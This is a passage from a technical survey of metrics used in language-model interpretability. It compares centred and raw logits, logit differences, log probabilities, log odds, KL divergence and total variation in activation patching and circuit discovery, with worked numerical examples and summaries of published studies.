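*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, weights the average change by the model's current probabilities. In the three-token example these are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the weighted average change is 0.910. The score is 0.090, and adding the three irrelevant tokens hardly changes it. The method applies the formula for the gradient of a log probability to a finite step, so it is accurate for small changes. Here it overstates the true change in log probability, 0.059, because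 the probabilities change as the component's contribution is added.

*DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method for language models, makes the answer exact by changing the weights. It weights each token by the logarithmic mean of its probabilities before and after the change, (p′ − p) / (ln p′ − ln p), divided by the sum of these means. In the example, the weights become 0.688, 0.253 and 0.059, and the score is 0.059. If several components each supplied part of the change in the logits, the same weights divide the whole change in log probability exactly among them.

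### Cosines between unembedding vectors

Adding v to every row also changes the cosine between tokens' vectors, the usual measure of their similarity. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 if they point in the same direction. In the two-entry example, adding (0, 5) to both Paris and Rome raises their cosine from 0.71 to 0.95. As v gets longer, all cosines between tokens approach 1.

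Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira measured the effect of centring the unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small. The average cosine between a token's unembedding vector and the average vector was 0.518 before centring and −0.005 after. The final normalisation step also adds a fixed bias vector, and centring changed the average cosine with that vector from −0.225 to 0.001.

We can learn little about the model from the two values near zero. Centred vectors sum to zero, so their average dot product with any fixed vector is exactly zero, and their average cosine can differ from zero only because the vectors have different lengths. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the model learned. For GPT-2's vocabulary that would be −0.00002. The paper's authors withdrew evidence from their own earlier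 report because it rested on this average.

Yamagiwa and colleagues make another, more informative comparison using the dot product of each token's vector with the bias vector. This dot product is a fixed part of the token's logit and reflects how readily the model produces the token in general. They wanted to scale all token vectors to length 1 before finding the tokens most closely associated with each attention head. Scaling the vectors without centring them left almost no correlation between the dot products before and after, but the correlation stayed strong when they centred first. They chose to centre, and note that centring doesn't change the softmax output.

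### What researchers do now

Many recent methods use quantities that don't change under a uniform shift of the logits. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers, to see which token the model would favour if it stopped there. According to *PatchLens* (2026), researchers usually display the top token with its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution, none of which depends on the shift. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, centres all logits over the vocabulary before comparing them.

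*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adapts a model by learning one number per token to add to its logits. To interpret these numbers, the paper uses the average change in a token's log probability at the positions where the model produces it. The paper's reason is that the same addition affects the probability differently in different contexts, but the learned numbers also have the shift problem, since adding 5 to all of them would not change the model's output probabilities.

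When a task has an obvious rival token, Chen, Plaat and van Stein subtract that token's vector instead of the average vector. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the rival of "Alice" is "Bob". Centring is then unnecessary, because any constant added to both logits cancels in the difference. They also use probabilities to test how their method assigns credit to input tokens. On 300 sentences, they erased tokens once from highest to lowest credit and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two curves of the target's probability. The area was 0.085 for their method and −0.001 for a random order.

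In their results, components in the first layer got high credit on every prompt, even on control prompts in which no name repeats and the task is absent. The components that earlier patching experiments had identified lost much of their credit on those controls. A large contribution to a logit may therefore be one that a component makes on every prompt, like a fixed bias, even when the scores are centred. Checking this requires an intervention or a matched control.

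Some methods still attribute raw logits, including the one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026). The paper lists as a limitation that the method misses components that suppress an answer, and it leaves attributing probabilities to future work.

### The case for raw logits

Raw logits often give sensible results, perhaps because centring often changes them little. A component's raw and centred scores differ by the dot product of its output with the average unembedding vector. If a head raises the Paris logit by 3 and leaves the other 50,256 logits unchanged, this dot product is only 0.00006, so the two scores nearly agree. Anyone who has used raw scores can calculate the dot product for each component and check that it is small compared with the gaps between the scores, in which case centring would not have changed the ranking. But in GPT-2 small the unembedding vectors share a strong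 common direction, as the cosine of 0.518 shows, so we can't assume the dot product is small.

Training with z-loss can also make the shift less arbitrary, because z-loss, unlike the ordinary loss, favours one shift over others. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) gives a general form of this penalty, which pulls ln Σ_j exp(z_j) towards a chosen constant c. If training held this quantity at exactly c for every input, a change in a raw logit between two inputs would equal the change in log probability. However, training does not normally include ablated or patched runs, so the penalty does not guarantee this equality for the runs that interpretability researchers compare.

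A deeper defence is that the shift g(x) in a trained model may contain real information about the input. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why logit gradients usually look sensible if the shift can make them arbitrary. To answer this, they treat exp(z_i), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of the image and class i. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of the "dog" logit then shows how to change the image to make it more typical of dogs. Under this interpretation, g(x) is no longer an arbitrary choice, because adding it changes which images are typical under the model.

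They predicted that logit gradients would look more sensible the better this implicit density matched real images. To test this, they trained versions of an image classifier with an extra loss term that either improved or worsened the match. They then generated images by following the logit gradient uphill and classified them with a separately trained model. It identified the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary model, 73% with the improved match and 16% with the worsened match. The highest rate, 80%, came from a third version trained only to keep its gradients small.

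The gradients of the two better versions were also better than the ordinary model's own gradients at finding pixels the ordinary model could do without. Although the logit gradients clearly contained information, Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid them, because they describe the implicit density and not how the classifier decides between classes. The researchers could not explain why ordinary training should produce a good match.

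Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found more direct evidence that the shift carries information. They trained a network to reconstruct a picture from a classifier's logits alone, then added the same constant to all the logits. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, constants between −0.3 and 0.3 mainly changed the reconstruction's contrast and sharpness, although in one picture three hockey players merged into one. The effect was much weaker for an ordinary classifier, with some colours changing.

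Teterwak and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, changing the brightness of the pictures and finding the constant that best restored the logits to their original values. This constant rose steadily with brightness in the adversarially trained classifier, but the relation was much weaker in the ordinary one. The loss does not reward a classifier for encoding brightness this way, so they attribute the encoding to a bias of the training procedure.

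Such findings support claims about what a particular network's logits encode. For example, a researcher could report that a component changes the average logit, and that the average logit varies with brightness. But these findings don't show that the component makes the model favour "dog" or "Paris", because the average logit has no effect on the choice between outputs.

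## Logit difference, log probability and probability in activation patching

Adding a constant to every logit changes the raw logits but not logit differences, log probabilities or probabilities. The choice among these three metrics can still affect which parts of a model appear to matter most.

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of a model into another. In the design of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the output comes from a clean run on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with Paris. It replaces the component's output in a corrupted run on a changed prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with Rome. The effect of the patch is the value of a measure in this patched run minus its value in the corrupted run:

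- effect on the logit difference = (z_Paris − z_Rome)_patched − (z_Paris − z_Rome)_corrupted
- effect on the log probability = ln p_Paris,patched − ln p_Paris,corrupted
- effect on the probability = p_Paris,patched − p_Paris,corrupted

Researchers often divide the first of these by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery.

Suppose a patch raises the probability of Paris from 1% to 2% on one prompt and from 50% to 51% on another. The probability rises by 1 percentage point on both prompts, but the log probability rises by 0.69 on the first and 0.02 on the second. These figures don't determine the change in the logit difference, which also depends on Rome's logit.

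### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to compute several measures and to trust the logit difference most when the measures give different results. Their main reason is that the residual stream is a sum, so apart from the effect of the final normalisation, a component's output changes the logit difference by a fixed amount, regardless of what the other components add.

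They illustrate this with a task called indirect object identification (IOI). In their example, John and Mary go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". An attention head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 would always add 1 to Mary's logit lead over John, but its effect on Mary's probability would depend on the rest of the model. If only the two names are likely, the head would raise Mary's probability from 50% to 73% when the two logits start equal, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% when Mary's logit is already 4 higher.

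The log probability also saturates, because it can't rise above 0. Heimersheim and Nanda plot the measures for GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The log probability of the answer flattens after about layer 17, where a modest rise in the logit difference corresponds to a jump in probability.

The logit difference also has the advantage of ignoring components that help both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount may be important for producing a name, but it doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. It has no effect on the logit difference, though it may raise the probability of Mary a lot.

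They concede that the logit difference can rise when a patch merely damages the model. Suppose that in the corrupted run Rome has a probability of 90% and a logit 6 higher than Paris. A patch then garbles the residual stream so badly that all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary become equally likely. The logit difference, Paris minus Rome, rises from −6 to 0. If it was 6 in the clean run, the patch seems to have restored half of the clean behaviour, but the probability of Paris has fallen from 0.22% to 0.002%.

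Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this in patching experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reporting the log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers alongside the logit difference.

### What changed when Zhang and Nanda switched measures

Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a model retrieves a fact while it processes the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject either by replacing it with a similar one or by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings, then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at each token position.

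For each measure they added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token, and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token matters more than the middle ones under both corruptions when measured by probability. With logit difference, it still matters slightly more under token replacement, but less under noise. Only the measure differs within each row, so a researcher who used noise would have reached opposite conclusions about which tokens matter more, depending on the measure.

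Zhang and Nanda also found that probability can miss components that hurt performance. Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small that make it worse at IOI. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Under token replacement, the logit difference detected both harmful heads, but probability missed one.

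Probability missed the head because the original answer had an average probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Patching the head lowered it by 2.2 points, but the detection threshold was 2.7. In another experiment, replacing all the names with unrelated ones cut the probability of the original answer to 0.05%. Probability then missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

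This is a good reason to avoid probability in that design, but not a reason to prefer the logit difference to the log probability. The log probability has no lower limit, so it drops by 2.3 nats when the probability falls from 3% to 0.3%. The problem should also be smaller when patching from the corrupted run into the clean one, because the answer then starts with a high probability. Zhang and Nanda tested only patches from the clean run into the corrupted one.

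Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite these experiments to support a general rule that researchers should ask, before drawing conclusions about a mechanism, how far their interpretation depends on how they measured it.

### When two measures can rank components differently

Suppose we have a single prompt and only two tokens with any noticeable probability. If d is the logit difference, the probability of the first token is

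p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

When only two tokens matter, the probability p rises whenever the logit difference d rises. All patches start from the same corrupted run, so d, p and ln p must rank all components in the same order. The rankings can disagree only if other tokens matter or if we average over several prompts.

If Paris, Rome and Lyon again have logits of 5, 3 and 2, Paris has a probability of 84.4%. One component lowers Rome's logit by 2, which raises the logit difference between Paris and Rome by 2 and the probability of Paris to 93.6%. Another raises Paris's logit by 1.5, which raises the logit difference by 1.5 and the probability to 96.0%. The first component ranks higher by logit difference, but the second ranks higher by probability and log probability, which always give the same ranking on a single prompt.

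Averaging can reverse a ranking of components even with two tokens. Suppose the baseline logit difference is 0 on one prompt and 4 on another. Component A adds 1 on the first prompt only, and component B adds 3 on the second only.

| Measure | A, prompt 1 | A, prompt 2 | A, mean | B, prompt 1 | B, prompt 2 | B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Log probability | 0.380 | 0 | 0.190 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
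| Probability | 0.231 | 0 | 0.116 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.009 |

B's average effect is three times A's when measured by logit difference, but A's is more than ten times B's when measured by probability. A small increase in the logit difference d raises the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that increase. This factor is 0.25 when the two answers have equal logits and 0.018 when their logits differ by 4. Averaging changes in probability therefore gives most weight to prompts on which the two answers are about equally likely.

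Probability is the better metric for how a component affects the model's answers, while the logit difference is better for how strongly it pushes towards the correct answer. If the model samples 1,000 answers, 500 to each prompt, A adds about 116 correct ones and B adds 9.

Changing the temperature can also reverse the ranking by probability, but not the ranking by logit difference. Dividing all logits by 3 divides both average effects on the logit difference (first row) by 3, so B stays ahead by the same ratio. But the average effects on probability become 0.041 for A and 0.060 for B, so B now has the larger average effect on probability too. Saying that A has the larger average effect on probability is therefore meaningful only if we specify the temperature, which we don't need to do when saying that B has the larger average effect on the logit difference.

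With two possible answers, we can sort each component's logit differences from the patched runs and compare the sorted lists place by place to check whether a change of measure could reverse a ranking. Patching A gives 1 and 4, and patching B gives 0 and 7. A is higher in the first place and lower in the second, so the measures may disagree. If B had given 2 and 7, it would have been higher in both places and would have ranked above A by every measure that increases with d, at any temperature. The same condition makes it meaningful to compare the mean hardness of two groups of minerals on an ordinal scale.

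Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's effect varies so much from one input to another that averages over a dataset give fragile results. Small changes in the data could produce very different circuits (sets of components that together perform a task). Researchers can't tell from an average alone whether their ranking would hold under another measure, so the results for each prompt are worth keeping.

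### Log odds

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because probability is insensitive near 0% and 100%, and log probability is insensitive near 100%. A rise from 99% to 99.9999% adds less than one percentage point of probability and only 0.01 nats of log probability, but it adds 9.22 nats of log odds. A fall from 1% to 0.0001% lowers log odds by the same amount.

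We can write the log odds of token i in terms of logits:

ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = z_i − ln Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_j)

The log odds are therefore a logit difference between one token and all the others combined. If a component raises z_i by c and leaves the other logits unchanged, the log odds rise by exactly c, whatever the starting probability. In the earlier patch that changed the logits of Paris, Rome and Lyon from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 5 and 2, the log odds of Paris fell by 2.74, while its logit lead over Rome fell by 3. The logit difference between two tokens equals the log odds when softmax runs over only those two tokens, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes for its own measure, the logit difference between two candidate answers.

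Wang and colleagues told Llama-2 chat models to answer factual questions without using a certain word. When that word was the correct answer, the models usually answered incorrectly. They divided the 7-billion-parameter model's final residual stream into 1,057 components. They copied components one at a time from a run that forbade the correct answer into a run that forbade another word, and measured the change in the correct answer's log odds. Copying the top 35 together suppressed the correct answer as strongly as copying all 1,057.

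Log odds are useful partly because independent pieces of evidence add up. If the components contributed independent evidence, the effect of copying several together would equal the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues found that this was nearly true for small numbers of components, but that larger groups had a greater effect than this sum.

Log odds don't require a choice of rival token, which is convenient when there is no obvious one. But they are less specific than a logit difference. A head that raises the logits of all names equally raises the log odds of Mary if tokens other than names have some probability, even though it doesn't change the logit difference between Mary and another name.

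Adding to the log odds multiplies the odds, so a feature's direct effect on the odds grows exponentially with its activation. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that stands for some concept, and its activation is how strongly it is present. Suppose a feature in the last layer doubles the odds of Paris against Rome when its activation is 1. At an activation of 4, it adds four times as much to the logit difference, so it multiplies the odds by 2^4 = 16. This applies to the feature's direct effect on the logits, with the final normalisation held fixed. Later layers may change the effect of a feature in an earlier layer.

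### Choosing the rival token

The size of a logit difference depends on the token we subtract. When the patch changes the logits for Paris, Rome and Lyon from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 5 and 2, Paris's logit difference falls by 3 nats against Rome but only 1 against Lyon. These differences measure different effects, so a researcher has to say which comparison token they chose and why.

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) compares the answer with the alternative that has the highest logit in the unmodified run, and keeps that alternative fixed. Suppose the answer, Paris, has a logit of 5, Rome has 3 and Lyon has 2, and an intervention lowers only Rome's logit, to 0. Paris's lead over Rome grows from 2 to 5. If we always used the alternative with the highest current logit, we would switch to Lyon, and the lead would grow only from 2 to 3. The paper fixes the tokens because such switches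 would make the measure respond less smoothly to an intervention.

Choosing which tokens to compare is harder when a model fails on a realistic task. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain such failures by attributing to each input token a share of the logit difference between a wrong token and a better alternative. They accept an alternative only if replacing the wrong token with it leads to a correct answer. They also require the wrong token's logit to be more than 1 nat higher, which makes that token at least 2.7 times as probable. They found suitable pairs for 41% of failures on a mathematics benchmark, but for only 17% on GAIA2, a benchmark for AI agents.

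In multiple-choice tasks, researchers can subtract the options' mean logit from the logit of the answer being studied. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of the nine other confidence levels. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit minus the mean change over all four options. It subtracts the mean to account for components that support the correct answer by lowering the other options' logits. Including the correct option in the mean makes every effect 3/4 as large as it would be if the mean covered only the other three, so the ranking of effects stays the same.

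Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, apply this idea to hundreds of words. They study how models distinguish living agents from inanimate causes, using prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for one like "storm". Their measure is the mean logit of 400 to 450 animate nouns minus the mean logit of a similar number of inanimate ones. On four models, they compare this measure with the same difference for only the highest-scoring nouns in each set and with the difference between the mean probabilities.

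They chose the full average because it covers both sets completely and was stable across models. They rejected probability because it compressed the scores into a narrow range. Some compression is inevitable, since the mean probability of 450 nouns can't exceed 1/450, or 0.22%. Summing the probabilities instead of averaging them would remove this limit.

The full average also has a drawback, because it gives the same weight to likely and unlikely nouns. Suppose a model given a sentence about a ship assigns "captain" a logit of 8, "lawyer" 0, "storm" 5 and "spoon" 4. The animate nouns have the lower mean, 4 against 4.5, although they hold 94% of the four words' combined probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the two sets' total probabilities would favour the animate nouns by 2.7. Punzo and colleagues considered using only the highest-scoring nouns because they worried that irrelevant words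 might dilute the signal.

Their choice of measure also affected which prompts they studied. They looked for circuits only in sentence pairs where the average logit difference had the expected sign for both sentences. In GPT-2, this was true of 4,721 of the 9,532 pairs.

When answers have several tokens, as numbers often do, a logit difference compares only one token from each answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) therefore sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in each answer and subtracts one total from the other. The result is the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so it generalises the logit difference.

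For some words, any choice of competing word for a logit difference would be arbitrary. "Ever", for example, normally needs a negative or similar context, and whether the context permits it has little to do with which other word could take its place. For such words, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares the log probability of the same word in two contexts, with and without the intervention.

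Some researchers still use probability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the probability of the correct label, True or False, minus the probability of the incorrect one. This difference has the same range on every prompt, but as the example of A and B shows, equal changes in probability can come from very different changes in the logits.

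### Is the logit difference a natural unit?

Heimersheim and Nanda call logits and logit differences natural units for transformers. They argue that a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, such as 1, but can't easily multiply it by 1.5. They admit that this doesn't hold everywhere and that the final normalisation is an important exception.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layer that write in directions the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Their output barely affects any logit directly, but it makes the residual stream larger, so the normalisation step divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks all logit differences by the same factor, as raising the temperature would. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) ablated three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Output entropy, a measure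 of the model's uncertainty, fell by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In versions of the model without normalisation, the same ablation had almost no effect on the loss.

Normalisation also affects ordinary components. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to a logit difference of 5, and removing it makes the residual stream 5% smaller. Normalisation then scales the remaining 4.9 up to 4.9/0.95, or 5.16, so removing a helpful head increases the logit difference. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) observed such increases for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A patching effect therefore includes both the component's own output and the rest of the network's response to the change.

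The size of a logit difference also depends on the temperature. This doesn't matter when we compare components of one model, because all effects change by the same factor, but that factor may differ between models. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord et al., 2024) reports both logits and probabilities, partly because models "often have different absolute logit scales".

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) relies on such sizes. It measures how far an intervention shifts the log odds between two words, and interprets shifts of 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate causal structure and shifts above 8 as strong mechanisms. These thresholds come from experiments on Pythia models of different sizes. At T = 1, a shift of 8 means that the intervention changed the odds by a factor of exp(8), or about 3,000. But a model that is more confident overall could reach 8 more easily without having a better-organised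 mechanism, so comparing mechanisms across models requires evidence that the models' logits have similar scales.

One remedy is to divide each effect by another effect in the same model, which cancels any common factor. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides by the effect of a reference patch that restores the last token's state after every remaining layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) divides by the spread of effects that random directions produce. This works if a model that responds strongly to one intervention responds strongly to all of them. The second paper found this pattern in three of its four tests. In the fourth, a questionnaire about risk-taking, the two kinds of response were almost unrelated across models, and the ratio between them ranged from 8 to 47.

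A larger logit difference is not always stronger evidence, even within one model. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part of a model's internal state to patch. In a small Qwen model given movie reviews, patching one learned direction in the final state changed the log odds between "terrible" and "great" three times as much as patching the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Patching the rest of the state must therefore change the log odds in the opposite direction, by about twice the whole effect. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state, rather than to maximize its own effect, removed most of the excess.

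## KL divergence and other measures of the whole output distribution

A logit difference compares two tokens and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. KL divergence compares the whole distribution before an intervention, p, with the whole distribution after it, p′:

KL(p‖p′) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / p′_i)

KL divergence averages the fall in each token's log probability, weighting each token by its original probability. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

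### KL as a function of the change in logits

Suppose an intervention adds d_i to the logit of token i. Softmax then multiplies each probability by exp(d_i) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p′_i = p_i exp(d_i) / E_p[exp(d)]

Here E_p means the average over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. Taking logarithms gives ln(p_i / p′_i) = ln E_p[exp(d)] − d_i, and averaging this over the tokens gives

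KL(p‖p′) = ln E_p[exp(d)] − E_p[d].

Shifting every d_i by the same constant adds that constant to both terms, so it cancels. For small changes, the formula reduces to half the variance of d under p, as *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives for interventions on a model's hidden activations. The shift doesn't affect this variance either, because variance measures spread around the average.

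For the component that changed the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 1, 1 and 0, the original probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The average of d is therefore 0.910 and the average of exp(d) is 2.564, so the KL is log(2.564) − 0.910 = 0.031 nats. The approximation is half the variance of d, which is 0.910 × 0.090 / 2 = 0.041. For the larger patch that changed the logits of Paris, Rome and Lyon from 5, 3 and 2 to 4, 5 and 2, the approximation gives 0.46 and the exact value is 0.79.

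*Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) points out that changes to rare tokens can produce almost no KL divergence, because the variance weights tokens by their probability. If an intervention adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, the token becomes 148 times as likely, but the KL is only 0.00014 nats. Someone who worries about a rare but harmful output should measure that output directly.

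The variance also grows with the square of the change. Halving the component's effect, to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, cuts the KL from 0.031 to 0.009. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses KL to measure the side effects of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. It interpolates between push strengths using the square root of KL, because for small pushes the root grows roughly in proportion to the strength.

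### Temperature, sign and direction

KL depends on the temperature T, because dividing the logits by T changes both p and d. Let X be the component in the example above, and let Y be a component that changes the same logits (2, 1 and 0) by 0.6, 0 and 0.

| Temperature | KL for X | KL for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.011 |

Y has a larger KL than X at T = 1 but a smaller KL at T = 2. So if we don't specify the temperature, the claim "Y changes the output more than X, as measured by KL" is not meaningful.

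KL also has no sign, so it can't show whether a component helps or harms the right answer. If two tokens start at 50% each, raising the first one's logit by 1 takes its probability to 73%, and lowering it by 1 takes it to 27%, but the KL is 0.12 nats in both cases.

Swapping the two distributions usually changes the KL divergence. For the Paris patch, KL(p‖p′) is 0.79 and KL(p′‖p) is 0.97. The gap is much larger if an intervention cuts the probability of one of two equally likely tokens to one in a million. KL(p‖p′) is then 6.2 nats and would grow without limit as the token became rarer, while KL(p′‖p) is 0.69 and can't exceed ln 2. KL(p‖p′) is large when an intervention nearly rules out something the model used to produce, and KL(p′‖p) is large when it introduces something the model almost never produced. *DV-Lens* (2026) gives a simple formula for the sum of the two directions, Σ_i (p_i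 − p′_i)(z_i − z′_i), which is 1.77 for the patch.

### Merging outcomes

KL also depends on what we count as an outcome. Suppose we divide the vocabulary into a set of answer tokens, A, and the rest, R. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses the chain rule to split the KL into three parts:

KL(p‖p′) = K_M + p_A K_A + (1 − p_A) K_R

K_M compares only the total probabilities of A and R. K_A compares how the two distributions divide probability among the answer tokens, and K_R does the same for the rest. If we merge all tokens within each group, only K_M remains. None of the three parts can be negative, so merging can't raise the KL.

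How much the KL falls when we merge tokens depends on the grouping. The Paris patch has a KL of 0.79 over three tokens. If we only ask whether the model answers Paris, we merge Rome and Lyon and get 0.75. If we ask whether it names a capital, we merge Paris and Rome and get 0.0007, because the patch moved nearly all the probability from one capital to another.

The tokenizer determines which outputs count as separate outcomes. If a model has separate tokens for "Yes" and "yes", an intervention that swaps their probabilities can produce a large KL divergence without changing any answer. Researchers who compare KL values should therefore use the same set of outcomes throughout and merge tokens that are equivalent for their question.

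### Why ACDC uses KL

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. It starts with all the connections in a model and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection if this raises the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a threshold.

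They preferred KL to the logit difference for two main reasons. KL doesn't require a choice of right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token prediction. It also reaches its minimum, zero, only when the circuit reproduces the model's output distribution. A search for a high logit difference has no such stopping point and can find a circuit that does the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. On the IOI task, some circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model. Aiming for the model's own logit difference was unstable, because a circuit could overshoot the target and the search would then discard components it would otherwise have kept.

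"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares the measures by how well ACDC recovers connections that people had already identified by hand. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL and 0.59 with the logit difference. On Greater-Than, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it scored 0.85 with KL and 0.46 with a difference in probabilities. The paper calls KL "the least flawed of all metrics" it tried.

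A drawback of KL is that it counts every change in the output, whether or not the change matters for the task. On a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function, a KL search that kept 34 of 1,377 connections found a circuit that favoured wrong variable names on average, with a logit difference of −1.7 against 0.48 for the full model. A circuit can therefore have a low KL and still fail at the task, and ranking circuits by KL can misorder them by task performance.

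Using KL also did little to help find heads that harm performance. On IOI, ACDC with KL kept these heads only at a threshold so low that it also kept many heads absent from the circuit found by hand. KL should do better than logit difference here, because removing a harmful head changes the output. A search for a high logit difference removes such heads because the score improves without them.

The small KL values in such searches are hard to compute accurately. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL is of order δ², but the usual formula adds much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, leaving rounding error. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, used KL to score connections in GPT-2 models one at a time. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, between 19% and 59% of the scores were negative or off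 by more than 10%, depending on the task and model. The errors were mostly in scores below a millionth of a nat, so the highest-scoring connections kept their order. In 16-bit arithmetic on GPT-2 medium, only 38% of the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were in the true top 1,000. Computing KL from differences between logits, rather than from rounded probabilities, removed nearly all the errors.

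KL is the more natural choice when the aim is to match a model's whole output. In *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation*, Kangaslahti, Geuter and colleagues (2026) build medium-sized models by replacing layers of a small model with layers of its larger teacher model. They choose the order of replacement by KL from the teacher, which often works better than replacing layers from last to first.

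### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. For the Paris patch it is 59 percentage points, the amount by which Rome's probability rises. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, use it to bound how much a change in the model can affect expected reward. If every output has a reward between −R and R, the expected reward changes by at most 2R times the total variation.

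Total variation grows in proportion to a small change in the logits, while KL grows with its square. Wu and Xu ran the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 questions in several number formats, and compared its first output token with a 32-bit run:

| Number format | Mean KL (nats) | Mean total variation | Questions with a new top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.000011 | 0.0012 | 3 |
| BF16 | 0.00080 | 0.010 | 9 |
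| BF16 with 8-bit weights | 0.010 | 0.036 | 22 |

KL is 70 times as large in the second row as in the first, and total variation is about 8 times as large, but the number of changed top tokens only triples. In both formats, the top token changed only on questions where the two highest logits were less than 0.25 apart.

Conversely, the KL can be positive even if the top token stays the same. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example with a KL of 0.092 nats. It also proves that if a model gives its top token a probability of at least 90%, any intervention that changes the top token produces a KL of at least 0.32 nats.

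The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL of two distributions from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and can't exceed ln 2 (0.69 nats). For the patch it is 0.20. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) uses it to compare a model's output distributions at consecutive steps of its reasoning. For small changes it is about a quarter of the KL, so the two measures usually rank small interventions the same way. Like KL, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence have no sign, depend on the temperature and can't rise when we merge outcomes.

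### What "twice the KL" means

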